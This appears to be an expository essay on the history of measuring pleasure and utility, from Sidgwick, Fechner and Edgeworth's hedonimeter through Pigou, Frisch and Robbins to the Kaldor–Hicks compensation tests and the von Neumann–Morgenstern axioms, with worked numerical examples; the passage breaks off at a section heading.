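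Spencer also argued from evolution that a person might aim at self-preservation instead of pleasure. Animals that enjoyed harmful things would have died out, so pleasure should go with whatever preserves life. Sidgwick replies that this holds only on average. Civilised people enjoy many unhealthy things, and many others that make no difference to how long they live. He also says that deductive methods in general must ultimately rest on observation, so somebody would still have to compare pleasures to test Spencer's theory.

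### Keeping a rough method

Despite these objections, Sidgwick says he still compares pleasures and pains and relies on the results in practice. He wanted another method to check and supplement the comparisons, but the substitutes he examined were either vague or dependent on the same comparisons. He also thought that rivals to hedonism faced a worse problem, because anyone who counts other things besides happiness as ultimately good has no criterion for weighing these goods against each other. This is a fair objection to a theory with many goods, but Sidgwick's own method is only a modest improvement, since it usually gives no confident answer about labour and rest. Moore was unconvinced, and argues in the chapter *Hedonism* of his *Principia Ethica* that Mill's ranking of some less pleasant states above more pleasant ones agrees with common sense, and that the value of such states cannot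 lie in their pleasure alone.

Rough comparisons are enough when the difference is large. If Dora's scores might be wrong by a quarter in either direction, a score of 20 means 15 to 25 and a score of 8 means 6 to 10, so she knows which pleasure is greater. She would be unsure if the scores were 10 and 8. But Sidgwick also holds that nobody can calculate the size of the error, so she cannot say exactly how large a gap she needs.

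Utilitarians have to make these comparisons for everyone an act affects, and Sidgwick admits that this greatly increases the difficulty. He suggests that they begin with common-sense morality, which he regards as unconsciously utilitarian to a large extent. But he thinks limited sympathy, ignorance of causes and false religions have distorted it, so he gives utilitarians the duty of revising it thoroughly.

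His method seems too weak for much of that work. It can show that a rule is wrong if the rule causes great misery and gives only a few people a trivial benefit. Many disputed rules, however, benefit many people slightly and harm a few severely, and knowing that each harm is much greater than each benefit is not enough to judge them. If a rule gives a thousand people a slight pleasure and one person a severe pain, a utilitarian should keep it if the pain is 800 times as great as each pleasure and abolish it if the pain is 1,200 times as great. Sidgwick doubted that people could compare even their own feelings this precisely, and in this case nobody has felt both the pleasure and the pain.

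## Could pleasure have a physical unit, as Edgeworth hoped?

A utilitarian needs a unit of pleasure to tell a pain that outweighs 800 slight pleasures from one that outweighs 1,200. People who did mathematics with pleasure were often mocked for lacking such a unit. Skyrms and Narens (2019), in *Measuring the hedonimeter*, quote an anonymous reviewer who complained in 1871 that the economist W. S. Jevons had no way of showing that, say, a steak and a beer give pleasure in the ratio of five to four. Francis Ysidro Edgeworth, an admirer of Sidgwick who later became a leading economist and statistician, thought that experimental psychology could supply a unit of utility, which here still means pleasure minus pain.

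### Counting the steps of a sensation

In the 1830s the German physiologist Ernst Weber asked people to compare weights. He found that the smallest difference they could notice, which psychologists call the *just-noticeable difference*, was roughly a fixed fraction of the weight. Someone who can just tell 102 grams from 100 will need about 204 grams to notice a difference from 200. This relationship, known as Weber's law, holds fairly well for several senses except near the extremes.

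In 1860 Gustav Fechner, a German physicist and philosopher, used Weber's law to build a scale of sensation. He started at the threshold, the weakest stimulus a person can feel at all, and counted just-noticeable differences upwards from there. If each step adds 2%, then *n* steps above a threshold I₀ the stimulus is

I = I₀ × 1.02ⁿ

so the number of steps is n = log(I/I₀) / log 1.02. Fechner then assumed that every step adds the same amount to the sensation. The strength of the sensation, S, is therefore proportional to *n*, and Fechner's law follows:

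S = c log(I/I₀)

where *c* is a constant. It takes 35 steps of 2% to double a weight, so going from 100 grams to 200 adds as much to the felt heaviness as going from 200 to 400.

Anyone can test Weber's law by checking which weights people can tell apart. These experiments do not test Fechner's assumption that every just noticeable difference adds the same amount of sensation, because they show only whether people notice a difference.

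### A unit of pleasure

Edgeworth first applied these ideas to ethics in 1877, in *New and Old Methods of Ethics*. As Baccini (2025), in *Edgeworth's exact and naturally weighted evolutionary utilitarianism*, explains, the book represents each person or animal by a "quasi-Fechnerian" function:

pleasure = k × (f(y) − f(β))

Here *y* is the amount of stimulus the individual receives, β is the threshold at which pleasure begins, and *k* is the individual's capacity for pleasure. The function *f* rises more and more slowly as the stimulus increases. If *f* is a logarithm, this is Fechner's law with pleasure in place of sensation.

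Two years later, in *The Hedonical Calculus*, Edgeworth defined the unit as the just-perceivable increment of pleasure. He counted all such increments as equal, whatever the pleasure and whoever feels it. Total happiness is the number of people enjoying themselves, times how long they do so, times how intensely, written as ∫∫∫ dn dt dp. If a concert is six increments above zero and a walk is three, an hour at the concert for one person is worth as much as an hour's walk for two people, or two hours' walk for one.

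Edgeworth reprinted the article in *Mathematical Psychics* (1881), the book for which economists remember him. *Economics and Ethics meet under the same umbrella* points out that he had been working on this utilitarian calculus long before he started on the economic calculus that fills the rest of the book. In 1881 he remarked that a census can count people and a clock can measure duration, so only the intensity of pleasure is peculiarly difficult to measure.

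### The hedonimeter

To clarify the idea of measuring intensity, Edgeworth asked his readers to imagine the hedonimeter, a perfect instrument that continuously records how much pleasure a person feels. Its needle moves up and down with the pleasure and leaves a trace on a surface moving past at a steady speed. The happiness between any two moments is the area between the trace and the zero line.

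Suppose Dora wears a hedonimeter while practising the trumpet. Her reading rises steadily from 0 to 8 increments in the first hour, stays at 8 for the second, and then drops to −2 for an hour because her lips are sore. Her total is the area under the curve, 4 + 8 − 2 = 10 increment-hours. Next door, Ed's reading is −3 for the two hours of practice, for a total of −6. On Edgeworth's axiom the two instruments have the same unit, so the evening adds 10 − 6 = 4 increment-hours to total happiness.

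Edgeworth suggested that thoughts and feelings may pass faster in some states than in others, so one hour might contain more experience than another. A full record would then need another dimension for speed. But he thought people probably combine speed and intensity into a single judgment, much as an examiner gives an essay one mark.

Nobody has built a hedonimeter. The online quotation collection *hedonimetry* sets Edgeworth's description of one beside a 2005 passage in which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Jason Riis propose a possible substitute. They thought the most promising physical sign of how someone feels was the difference in electrical activity between the left and right sides of the front of the brain. But researchers have to check any such signal against what people report. If the signal doubled, only the reports could show whether the pleasure had doubled too, so the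 instrument could measure pleasure only in whatever unit the reports have.

### Larger shares for larger capacities

Edgeworth drew practical conclusions without measuring pleasure. He argued that mathematics can work with facts such as a quantity rising more and more slowly, and compared his problem to dividing a stock of fuel among engines of different efficiency. One can prove some properties of the best division without knowing how much energy each engine produces.

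Edgeworth says that one person has a greater capacity for happiness than another if they get more pleasure from the same means (mostly wealth) and also gain more pleasure from the same increase in means. He also postulates that each addition to a person's means adds less pleasure than the one before. Fechner's law describes the same pattern for sensation, which grows by less with each addition to the stimulus. Rival formulas of the time also had this property, so Edgeworth's argument does not depend on the law being logarithmic.

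Suppose everyone receives just enough to reach zero happiness, and the rest is then handed out a little at a time, with each portion going where it produces the most pleasure. The first portion goes to someone with the highest capacity for happiness. The next goes to another person with the same capacity, since the first now gains less from more. When a further portion would produce more pleasure in the group with the next highest capacity, that group starts to receive some too. People with equal capacities end up with equal shares, and people with greater capacities get more.

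Suppose Ann and Bob have 12 units of means to divide between them, and each person's pleasure is k × log₂(y), where k is their capacity for pleasure and y is their share of the means. One unit therefore gives a person zero pleasure. Ann's capacity is 2 and Bob's is 1.

| Ann's share | Bob's share | Ann's pleasure | Bob's pleasure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 5.2 | 2.6 | 7.8 |
| 8 | 4 | 6.0 | 2.0 | 8.0 |
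| 10 | 2 | 6.6 | 1.0 | 7.6 |

The total is largest when Ann gets twice as much as Bob. If their capacities were equal, they should get 6 each. Baccini notes that Fechner had illustrated the ideal distribution with the same sum, splitting 12 into two parts with the largest possible product. The split with the largest product also has the largest sum of logarithms, because adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the original numbers. Fechner also allowed unequal shares for differences in merit, education and status.

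By the same reasoning, the strongest should do so much more work than the others that they end up more tired. But Edgeworth thought that in a famine even people with unequal capacities should get nearly equal shares, because no refined pleasure could make up for starvation.

Edgeworth's conclusions about population were much harsher. He argued that if capacity is inherited, the next generation will be happiest when everyone above a certain level of capacity has as many children as possible and everyone below it has none. He added that it would be wrong to sacrifice the present to the future without "the highest scientific certainty", and suggested emigration and celibate monasteries as consolations for those not selected.

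Edgeworth's argument depends on who has the greater capacity for pleasure, which he supposed rises with evolution. In 1877 he wrote that sound utilitarianism never meant a gorilla like Mr. Pongo, a celebrity at the time, "to count for one". In 1879 he extended the argument to privileges of birth, talent, civilisation and the male sex, although he granted that the prevailing opinions about women might be false. He based these rankings on the assumption that refined people feel more pleasure, and had no measurements to support them.

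Historians disagree about how much the prejudice shaped Edgeworth's scheme. Baccini reports that the economist Peter Newman saw a neutral utilitarian scheme with social Darwinism added to it, whereas Baccini himself thinks eugenic aims shaped the scheme from the start. The formula does not determine whose *k* is largest, and a working hedonimeter might have measured a higher *k* in the pauper than in the aristocrat. A low capacity need not be permanent either. The early socialist William Thompson had objected that differences in capacity come from education. Edgeworth replied that heredity had refuted this, and that Thompson's view would imply equality only if further education brought diminishing improvement. But if Thompson was even partly right, measuring people's present capacities and rewarding the highest would penalize people for not having been taught.

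### Are the steps equal?

Edgeworth argues that just-perceivable increments of pleasure should be treated as equal within one mind. If Dora preferred one such increment to another, the preferred one would have to be more pleasant. It would then contain at least two increments, so it would not be the smallest she could perceive.

This works only if Dora is equally perceptive at every level of pleasure. The smallest difference a kitchen scale registers might be one gram, while a bathroom scale's might be a hundred. Similarly, if Dora notices tiny differences between faint pleasures but only large ones between intense pleasures, her twentieth increment may contain far more pleasure than her first. Her perceptiveness might also vary from day to day. When she is tired, she may distinguish five levels between neutral and delighted instead of ten, but it doesn't follow that delight has become half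 as pleasant.

Later work on the senses counts against the assumption. In the 1950s Stevens asked people to assign numbers directly to how bright or loud things seemed. Their answers fitted a power of the stimulus better than its logarithm, which implies that steps high on the scale add more to the sensation than steps near the threshold. The numbers may not mean exactly what they appear to, but the result at least shows that the steps are not obviously equal.

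An experimenter can add grams to a weight until someone notices, but friendship and good jokes have no similar quantity to increase. Edgeworth relied on the psychologist Wilhelm Wundt for the claim that Fechner's method can measure sensuous pleasures. He extended the claim to all other pleasures because utilitarians hold that all pleasures are commensurable. Sidgwick had called this commensurability an assumption that experience cannot verify.

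Comparing pleasure between two people is harder. Suppose Bob is a trained wine taster who can distinguish twenty levels of enjoyment between an indifferent glass and the best he has ever had, while Cat can distinguish ten. Edgeworth's axiom implies that the best wine gives Bob twice as much pleasure as it gives Cat. But they may enjoy it equally, with Bob making finer distinctions. Counting increments gives twenty and ten in either case, so it cannot show which is true.

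Edgeworth thought that comparing different people's pleasures was the same sort of problem as comparing one's own, only with more uncertainty, and that more observations could make up for this. Averaging reduces random errors but not systematic ones. If trained tasters in general have smaller increments than other people, surveying a thousand of them will not correct the error.

Edgeworth did not claim to have proved the axiom. He compared it to the rule in probability that cases count as equally likely if we have no reason to favour any of them, and called both practical principles. He also held that the equality would be exact only for perfectly evolved minds. One could go further and treat the axiom as a moral rule that every noticeable improvement in someone's life matters equally, which would avoid the question of how large the increments are. But a utilitarian who cares about pleasure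 has no evident reason to give someone's enjoyment more weight because they are good at telling one level of it from the next.

### Fisher's objection

Irving Fisher, in *Mathematical investigations in the theory of value and prices*, gave economists a reason to drop the unit. He had almost finished the book when he first saw *Mathematical Psychics*, and he replied in the preface, dated 1892. A physicist, he wrote, would certainly be wrong to define the unit of force as the smallest muscular sensation. The same push would then measure differently depending on whether the arm was tired or fresh. Physicists define force by its effect on objects, and Fisher wanted economists to define utility by its connection with the goods people exchange. He called it "inappropriate and vicious" to foist psychology on economics.

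This argument is persuasive for someone who wants to explain prices, but less so for a hedonist, who wants to know about the feeling itself. Physicists can ignore the feeling of force because force exists outside the muscles that feel it, but someone studying how heavy things seem would be right to ask about muscular sensations. Fisher's implied complaint that the unit is unstable still applies, and Edgeworth had half conceded it by admitting that he was leaving the firm ground of physical analogy.

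Chaigneau (2014), in *Edgeworth versus Fisher on utility measurement*, traces Fisher's ordinal notion of utility to this dispute, which was partly about where economics ends and psychology begins. Even so, Fisher and Ragnar Frisch later tried to estimate the marginal utility of money from people's spending. Colander (2007) writes in *Edgeworth's Hedonimeter and the Quest to Measure Utility* that economists abandoned both approaches in the 1930s.

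### Time in place of probability

Skyrms and Narens put one person's pleasures on a scale without counting increments. They kept the mathematics that von Neumann and Morgenstern applied to gambles, but replaced the probability of getting a prize with the share of time spent at a given intensity of pleasure. They took this idea from a 1997 paper by Kahneman and two colleagues on adding up momentary pleasure.

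The first stage compares episodes of the same length. Suppose Dora finds an hour of moderate pleasure exactly as good as 15 minutes of intense pleasure plus 45 minutes of faint pleasure. Moderate pleasure then lies a quarter of the way from faint to intense. This gives an interval scale that doesn't yet have a real zero.

The second stage allows episodes of different lengths. An episode that lasts no time must have a value of zero. An intensity is therefore zero if an episode of it, however long, is neither better nor worse than no episode. This gives a definite meaning to Sidgwick's hedonic zero. Yee (2024), in *Edgeworth's mathematization of social well-being*, finds no clear argument for such a zero in Edgeworth's book of 1877. Once zero is fixed, durations give the ratios between intensities. If an hour of intense pleasure is as good to Dora as five hours of faint pleasure, the two intensities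 are 5 and 1, and moderate pleasure is 2. The numbers 50, 10 and 20 would work equally well. Pleasure is then on a ratio scale, like length.

The theorem says that such numbers exist if Dora's preferences between episodes satisfy certain axioms, and these assume a good deal:

- *Completeness.* Dora can rank any two episodes or judge them exactly equal. Sidgwick often could not do this for labour and rest.
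- *Independence.* If two episodes have a part in common, replacing that part with something else in both does not change which is better.
- *Continuity.* Her ranking never jumps as the proportions of time change gradually, so there is always a mixture that balances exactly.
- *The Archimedean property.* No pleasure is so superior that a long enough stretch of a lesser one could not match it. Anyone who thinks that some of Mill's higher pleasures outweigh any amount of the lower ones will reject this.

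Skyrms and Narens acknowledge that completeness, continuity and the Archimedean property are psychologically questionable. The order of the parts must also make no difference, unless it changes how intense the pleasures are, as eating dessert first would.

Even if Dora meets every condition, the theorem does not connect her unit with Ed's. Skyrms and Narens conclude that sums across people are meaningless on this scale, but products are not. Suppose Peter gets 5 from option A and 4 from option B, while Paul gets 2 and 3. Both options sum to 7. Multiplying Peter's numbers by 100 describes his pleasures just as well, but A's sum is then 502 and B's is 403. B has the larger product both before the change (12 to 10) and after it (1,200 to 1,000).

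Multiplying is a different moral rule from adding, and it gives awkward results when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose one option gives Adam 1 and Eve 5, and another gives Adam 5 and Eve 1. Each has a product of 5. If a coin toss decides between them, Adam and Eve can each expect 3, and the product of their expectations is 9, so the toss ranks well above either of its possible results. A planner can avoid this by multiplying first and then averaging, which values the toss at 5. But then a certain 3 for each of them, with a product of 9, ranks above the toss, although Adam and Eve are both indifferent between the two.

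Pain causes worse problems. When everyone is in pain, Skyrms and Narens multiply the amounts and put a minus sign in front. Pains of 1 and 20 come to −20, and pains of 5 and 5 come to −25, so by this rule it is better for one person to bear nearly all the suffering. When some people are happy and others are in pain, they find no sensible rule. Dora's trumpet practice mixes happiness and pain in this way, as do most decisions for which anyone would want a utilitarian calculation.

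## Why did economists replace pleasure with money?

Fisher had urged economists to stop measuring sensations and look at the goods people exchange. Those goods have prices, so money was the obvious unit. The Cambridge economist Arthur Cecil Pigou, who hoped economics could relieve poverty, based a theory of welfare on money. In *The Economics of Welfare*, Pigou (1920) held that welfare consists of states of consciousness, but thought nobody could study everything that affects it. He studied only the part that people can relate to "the measuring-rod of money", which he called economic welfare.

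Pigou used "utility" to mean satisfaction. Many of his critics in the 1930s used it to mean a number representing a person's preferences, and they saw no way to add such numbers across people.

### What money measures

Like Bentham, Pigou measured satisfaction by what people would pay, using the amount they would pay to avoid losing it. If Ann would pay £2 to keep her newspaper and £1 to keep her morning coffee, she presumably expects about twice as much satisfaction from the newspaper. In *Some Aspects of Welfare Economics*, Pigou (1951) points out that this works only for small parts of a person's satisfaction. Someone with £1,000 a year gets far more than 1,000 times the satisfaction of their last pound, because they spent the earlier pounds on things they needed more. Payments also reflect how strongly people desire things, and Pigou agreed with Sidgwick that strength of desire is an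 imperfect guide to satisfaction.

By 1951 Pigou had given up the idea that satisfactions have numerical amounts. He thought a person could judge that one satisfaction was greater than another, and could in principle compare the gaps between satisfactions, but could not say that one income gave twice as much satisfaction as another. He accepted that this left some questions without an answer, including whether a larger population of less satisfied people would have more total welfare.

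Measuring welfare in money also leaves things out. Pigou observed that when the industrial revolution moved cottagers into factories, it affected more than production. He was concerned that a reform might raise economic welfare but damage other parts of welfare. Conversely, giving workers more control over their workplaces might increase total welfare even if it reduced economic welfare. He did not mind that economic welfare is a poor guide to the level of total welfare, since a reform that raises economic welfare and leaves the rest unchanged still raises the total.

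### The case for transfers

Pigou's most controversial conclusion was that moving income from the rich to the poor usually increases economic welfare. Like Bentham and Edgeworth, he held that an extra pound adds less utility the more money someone already has, which economists call diminishing marginal utility. In *The Economics of Welfare* he concludes that a transfer from a rich person to a poorer one "of similar temperament" must add to total satisfaction if it does not shrink the national income. He adds that the rich get much of their satisfaction from being richer than other people, which they keep if all their incomes fall together.

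The condition about temperament matters because Edgeworth had supposed that refined people get more pleasure from the same means. Pigou granted that his argument would be in serious doubt if the rich were inherently better at enjoying income, but he thought the differences came mostly from habit and upbringing. People who suddenly get more money may waste it at first, but they learn to enjoy it, or their children do. In 1951 he imagined two students touring the Continent by the same route, one staying in youth hostels and the other in luxury hotels. Each was used to travelling that way, and Pigou saw no reason to think the rich student had a better time.

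He worried more about incentives. Steep taxes may discourage work and investment, and a badly designed scheme could shrink the national income so much that the poor end up with less than before.

### Estimating the value of a pound

Pigou's argument gives a direction for policy but no amounts. To set a tax schedule, a utilitarian also needs to know how fast marginal utility falls as income rises. Edgeworth discussed one principle of fair taxation, that everyone should give up the same amount of utility. Suppose one person has an income of £100 and another £200. If a pound is worth half as much to the richer person, they should pay twice as much tax, which is the same percentage of their income. If a pound is worth less than half as much to them, they should pay a higher percentage.

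Dimand (2023), in *Irving Fisher, Ragnar Frisch, and the Elusive Quest for Measurable Utility*, describes how Fisher and the Norwegian economist Ragnar Frisch independently looked for the answer in what people buy. Both wanted to find a type of good whose marginal utility depends only on how much of it a person consumes. Frisch chose sugar. A household that spends its money sensibly buys sugar until the last kilogram is worth exactly its price, so

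marginal utility of sugar = price of sugar × marginal utility of money

Suppose a household with an income of £100 buys 10 kilograms of sugar at £1 each. Later its income is £200 and sugar costs £1.60 a kilogram, with other prices unchanged, and it still buys 10 kilograms. Since the amount of sugar has not changed, neither has its marginal utility. An extra pound must therefore give the household 1/1.6, or 0.625, of the utility it gave before.

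In 1926 Frisch tried the method on monthly French figures for June 1920 to December 1922, using real income, sugar sales at a cooperative and the price of sugar relative to the cost of living. In 1932, with more data, he found that doubling a person's income reduces the value of extra money by less than half, as in the sugar example. Fisher found this startling, because equal sacrifice would then require regressive taxes. If an extra pound is worth 0.625 times as much to someone with £200 as to someone with £100, the richer person gives up as much utility by paying £1.60 (0.8%) as the poorer person does by paying £1 (1%).

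These results depend on strong assumptions. Frisch had to assume that the value of sugar does not depend on other goods, although people who can afford more tea presumably have more use for sugar. He had no figures for individuals, so he treated all buyers as one average person. He also assumed that the value of a pound depends only on income and the general cost of living, not on the prices of particular goods. The economist Roy Allen called this an "extra, and most serious, assumption". Frederick Waugh, who had studied with Frisch, used the whole American diet as a yardstick because food consumption per head seemed almost constant from year to year, but later writers found the data less convenient.

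Frisch's assumption about sugar also rules out a possibility that the spending data cannot. Suppose we represent a household's preferences by adding the logarithms of two amounts, sugar and everything else. Multiplying the two amounts ranks every combination in the same order, so the household's purchases cannot show which formula gives its true utility. Yet if its income doubles, the marginal utility of money halves under the sum of logarithms and doubles under the product. Frisch's assumption excludes the product, because under that formula extra sugar is more valuable to a household that has more of everything else.

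### Robbins's objection

Lionel Robbins, an economist in London, argued that the case for transfers from rich to poor depended on a comparison that no observation could check. In *An Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science*, Robbins (1932) accepted that each person can rank the uses of their income, and that extra income goes to less important uses. But this ranking only compares one person's options with each other. Concluding that a rich person's last pound matters less than a poor person's requires comparing the satisfactions of two people.

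Ann's choices reveal what she prefers, but not whether she gets more satisfaction from £1,000 than Bob gets from £2,000. Asking them does not settle this, because each may claim to get more. A blood test, Robbins says, would be "a test of blood, not satisfaction". He imagines a visitor who insists that members of his caste get ten times as much satisfaction from the same income as members of a lower caste. People might find this claim hateful, but they could not show that it was false.

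Economists also don't need to compare different people's satisfaction to explain prices. When Robbins buys a loaf for sixpence, they assume he prefers it to anything else sixpence would buy, but they don't need to know whether he gains more from the sale than the baker does.

Robbins firmly believed that modern societies are unstable unless they treat people as equals. He objected only to presenting the assumption of equality as a scientific finding, and he made the same complaint about Fisher and Frisch. His 1938 comment, *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, described the practical implications of his differences with the economist Roy Harrod as "very slender".

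Robbins also held that even if a change were proved to increase total satisfaction, it would not follow that anyone ought to make it, because no "ought" follows from an "is". In *Robbins and the Separation of Ethics and Economics*, Mongin (2008) considers this principle essentially unrelated to the complete separation of ethics and economics that Robbins wanted.

Pigou replied in 1951 that nobody can prove that other people exist either, yet everybody is sure of it. He argued that people from the same country are much alike, on average, in ways observers can test, so it is reasonable to infer that their satisfactions are alike too, unless there is some special reason to doubt it. He claimed this only for representative members of large groups, such as the citizens of Birmingham and the citizens of Leeds. This seems a good answer to Robbins's visitor, who offered no evidence of a tenfold difference,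 but it is less useful when two groups differ in some relevant way, such as health. John Harsanyi later gave a different answer based on choices between gambles, and Ng's *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* defends comparing different people's satisfactions, using Edgeworth's just-perceivable increment.

### Changes that harm nobody

Many economists sided with Robbins, which left them with few ways to judge a policy. They could still approve of a change that benefits at least one person and harms nobody, because that judgment doesn't require any comparison between people. Economists now call such a change a Pareto improvement, after Vilfredo Pareto, and call a situation Pareto optimal if no such change is possible.

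But many very different situations are Pareto optimal. If Ann has all the food and Bob is starving, the situation is Pareto optimal as long as Ann would mind losing any of it. Most real policies also harm somebody. Hicks (1939), in *The Foundations of Welfare Economics*, observes that any ordinary reform in a market economy changes prices, which benefits one side of the market and harms the other.

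Harrod had pointed to the 1846 repeal of the Corn Laws, British taxes on imported grain. Repeal made food cheaper but threatened landlords' incomes, so economists who refused to compare the two effects could not even recommend free trade. Nicholas Kaldor proposed a solution in 1939. According to *Welfare Economics* (1987) in The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics, he argued that economists need only show that the rest of the community would still be better off even if it fully compensated everyone who lost.

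Hicks adopted Kaldor's idea a few months later. He compared adding up people's satisfactions to taking a temperature with many thermometers that work on different principles. Any total requires weights, and he saw no reason to prefer one set to another, including equal weights. Kaldor's approach seemed to avoid this problem. Under the resulting compensation test, a change is an improvement if the gainers could compensate the losers and still gain, even if they never pay the compensation. Hicks regarded payment as a question of distribution, and he thought there was no generally acceptable principle for settling such questions.

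Hicks believed this made welfare economics immune to objections like Robbins's. Mongin argues instead that Robbins's separation of ethics from economics conflicted with the basic assumptions of the new school. Even someone who approves only of Pareto improvements is making the value judgment that it is good for people to get what they prefer.

### Passing the test while utility falls

Suppose a policy gives a rich person £100 and costs a poor person £80. The policy passes the test because the rich person could pay the poor person £80 and keep £20. To see what happens to total utility, suppose that their incomes are £10,000 and £1,000 and that each person's utility is the natural logarithm of their income, on a shared scale.

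| | Rich person | Poor person | Change in total utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | £10,000 | £1,000 | |
| After, with no compensation | £10,100 | £920 | −0.073 |
| After, with £80 compensation | £10,020 | £1,000 | +0.002 |

Without compensation, the rich person would have to gain about £870 to outweigh the poor person's loss of £80. The opposite policy, which costs the rich person £100 and gives the poor person £80, fails the test even though it would raise total utility by 0.067.

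Using the compensation test to measure total utility therefore means counting every pound equally, whoever has it. Hicks had criticised Pigou for ignoring the difference between a rich person's pound and a poor person's when valuing the national income, but adding up uncompensated gains and losses ignores this difference too. In 1951, Pigou held that the possibility of compensation shows a potential increase in welfare, and that calling this an actual increase is misleading.

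### Scitovsky's reversal

When money is the only good, the test at least gives consistent answers. Tibor Scitovsky showed in 1941 that it may not do so when there are several goods. Suppose Ann and Bob could be in either of two states:

| | Ann has | Bob has |
|---|---|---|
| State A | 2 loaves | 1 pint of milk |
| State B | 1 loaf | 2 pints of milk |

Ann would rather have one loaf and one pint than two loaves. Bob would rather have one of each than two pints.

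In a move from A to B, Bob gains a pint and Ann loses a loaf. Bob could then give Ann a pint. She would have a loaf and a pint, which she prefers to her two loaves in A, and he would have one pint, as in A. If he gave her slightly less than a pint, both could be better off than in A, so the move passes the test.

In a move from B to A, Ann gains a loaf and Bob loses a pint. Ann could then give Bob a loaf. He would have one of each, which he prefers to his two pints in B, and she would have one loaf, as she did in B. If she gave him slightly less than a loaf, both could be better off than in B. This move also passes the test, so each state counts as an improvement on the other.

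The contradiction arises because the test compares every possible way of sharing the new goods with only the actual way of sharing the old ones. To fix this, Scitovsky added a requirement that the losers could not bribe the gainers to give up the change. Textbooks often name this requirement after Hicks and the original one after Kaldor. Ann could offer Bob most of a loaf to stay in A instead of moving to B, and he would accept. The move therefore fails the combined test, and so does the move back.

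### Circles and false gains

W. M. Gorman showed in 1955 that the double test can still rank policies in a circle. Suppose a government can choose among three policies. For each policy, the table gives the highest level of wellbeing Bob could reach at each level Ann might have, if they shared out the goods differently. The numbers only rank each person's levels of wellbeing.

| Ann's level | Bob's best under A | Bob's best under B | Bob's best under C |
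|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 9 | 7 |
| 2 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 2 |

Without compensation, policy A leaves Ann at 1 and Bob at 8, B leaves them at 2 and 5, and C leaves them at 3 and 2. Moving from A to B helps Ann and harms Bob. But under B, Ann could go back to 1 and let Bob have 9, which would more than compensate him. Under A, no way of sharing the goods gives Ann 2 and Bob 5, so Bob cannot compensate her for staying with A. B therefore beats A. By the same reasoning, C beats B, and A beats C.

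Paul Samuelson had already proposed a stricter condition in 1950. A policy is potentially better than another only if it would allow Bob a higher level whatever level Ann has, so its column must have the larger number in every row. This condition cannot rank policies in a circle, but none of the three policies meets it against either of the others. A policy that met it would make a better result possible, but the actual distribution might still be worse.

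Estimating each person's gain or loss in money and adding up the results is usually easier than working out every possible way of sharing the goods. Robin Boadway showed in 1974 that the total can be positive even when compensation is impossible. Suppose Ann has 4 loaves and 4 bottles of wine, and Bob has 1 bottle. Bob wants only wine. Ann ranks combinations by multiplying the number of loaves by the number of bottles. A loaf and a bottle each cost £1.

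The government now moves 3 bottles from Ann to Bob. Ann has plenty of bread compared with wine, so if wine stays at £1, the price of a loaf falls to 25p. Bob's extra bottles are worth £3. Ann's remaining goods are worth £2, but at the new prices she would need £4 to get back to her old level, by buying 8 loaves and 2 bottles (8 × 2 = 4 × 4). She has therefore lost £2, and together they seem to have gained £1.

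But nobody has produced anything, and there are only 4 loaves for Ann to buy. Ann can be made as well off as before only if all 3 bottles are returned, which leaves Bob with no gain. If the government does return them, the same method shows another gain of £1. The error comes from assuming that prices would stay the same while Ann spent her compensation. It disappears when a change is too small to affect prices.

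### Defending the tests

I. M. D. Little objected in 1950 that the compensation tests ignore distribution. The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics gives his example of a change that makes the wealthiest man in England £1,000,000,000 richer. It could pass even if poor people bore the cost, as long as he could afford to compensate them. Little wanted economists to ask both whether the losers could bribe the gainers to oppose the change and whether the redistribution was good. This explicitly brings back the kind of value judgment that Kaldor and Hicks had tried to leave out.

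One defence is that the tests never measured total welfare. *Kaldor on Welfare* (Graaff, 1989) treats Kaldor's test as a test of economic efficiency. Hicks wanted to separate efficiency from distribution because he feared that people would otherwise judge reforms by their fairness alone. He also thought that economic progress had left too many victims, and he advised economists to consider each reform together with some way of compensating the losers, and to count any production lost through the compensation itself before approving the reform. If a reform passes on these terms and the losers do receive compensation, it is a Pareto improvement, so nobody has to compare Ann's welfare with Bob's.

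Hicks later defended the tests even when the winners don't compensate the losers. If a society adopts every reform that passes, the same people are unlikely to lose every time. Suppose each of 100 reforms gives £100 to one of two people and costs the other £80. If each person wins 50 times, both end up £1,000 better off. This is probably the best argument for the tests, but it requires gains and losses to be spread fairly evenly. If one person is richer and wins 90 times, they gain £8,200 and the other loses £6,200. The rich may well win more often, because they can pay more for what they want.

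Taxes and benefits could correct some of this. If they made an extra pound equally valuable to everyone, adding up small gains and losses in money would lead to the same conclusion as adding up utility. But a government would have to compare different people's utility to know when it had reached that point. Because taxes high enough to get there would shrink the national income, a utilitarian government would probably stop well short, leaving an extra pound worth more to a poor person than to a rich one.

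## Can choices between gambles supply numbers that may be added across people?

Robbins doubted that any observation could compare two people's satisfaction, and many economists of his time also stopped using cardinal numbers for one person's satisfaction. If Ann preferred tea to coffee and coffee to milk, they would infer only that order, not how much more she liked one drink than another. In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed that choices can be used to infer more than an order when some of the options are gambles. In this section, utility means a number that represents such choices.

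Suppose Ann prefers tea to coffee and coffee to milk, and she can have either coffee or a coin toss between tea and milk. If she takes the coffee, the step from milk to coffee seems to matter more to her than the step from coffee to tea. Changing the odds of the gamble can show how much more.

### The axioms

The method works only if Ann's preferences are consistent in certain ways. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, list four axioms, which in Ann's case come to this:

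- *Completeness.* Given any two gambles, Ann prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- *Transitivity.* If she likes one gamble at least as much as a second, and the second at least as much as a third, she likes the first at least as much as the third.
- *Independence.* If she prefers one gamble to another, mixing the same chance of some third gamble into both does not change her preference.
- *Continuity.* If she prefers one outcome to a second and the second to a third, a large enough chance of the first, with the third otherwise, is better than the second for certain. A small enough chance is worse.

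She must also ignore how many stages a gamble has. A half chance of a half chance of a prize has to be the same to her as a quarter chance.

Continuity implies that if Ann prefers £2 to £1 and £1 to death, she would risk death for the extra pound if the risk were small enough. People already accept a small risk of death when they cross a road for something worth less than a pound. Independence is more controversial. Someone might prefer £3,000 for certain to an 80% chance of £4,000, but prefer a 20% chance of £4,000 to a 25% chance of £3,000. The second pair is the first pair with a 75% chance of nothing mixed into both options, so these preferences violate independence. As Lenfant recounts, the French economist Maurice Allais argued at a conference in Paris in 1952 that economists needed a more complex and realistic model of choice under risk.

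### From a question to a number

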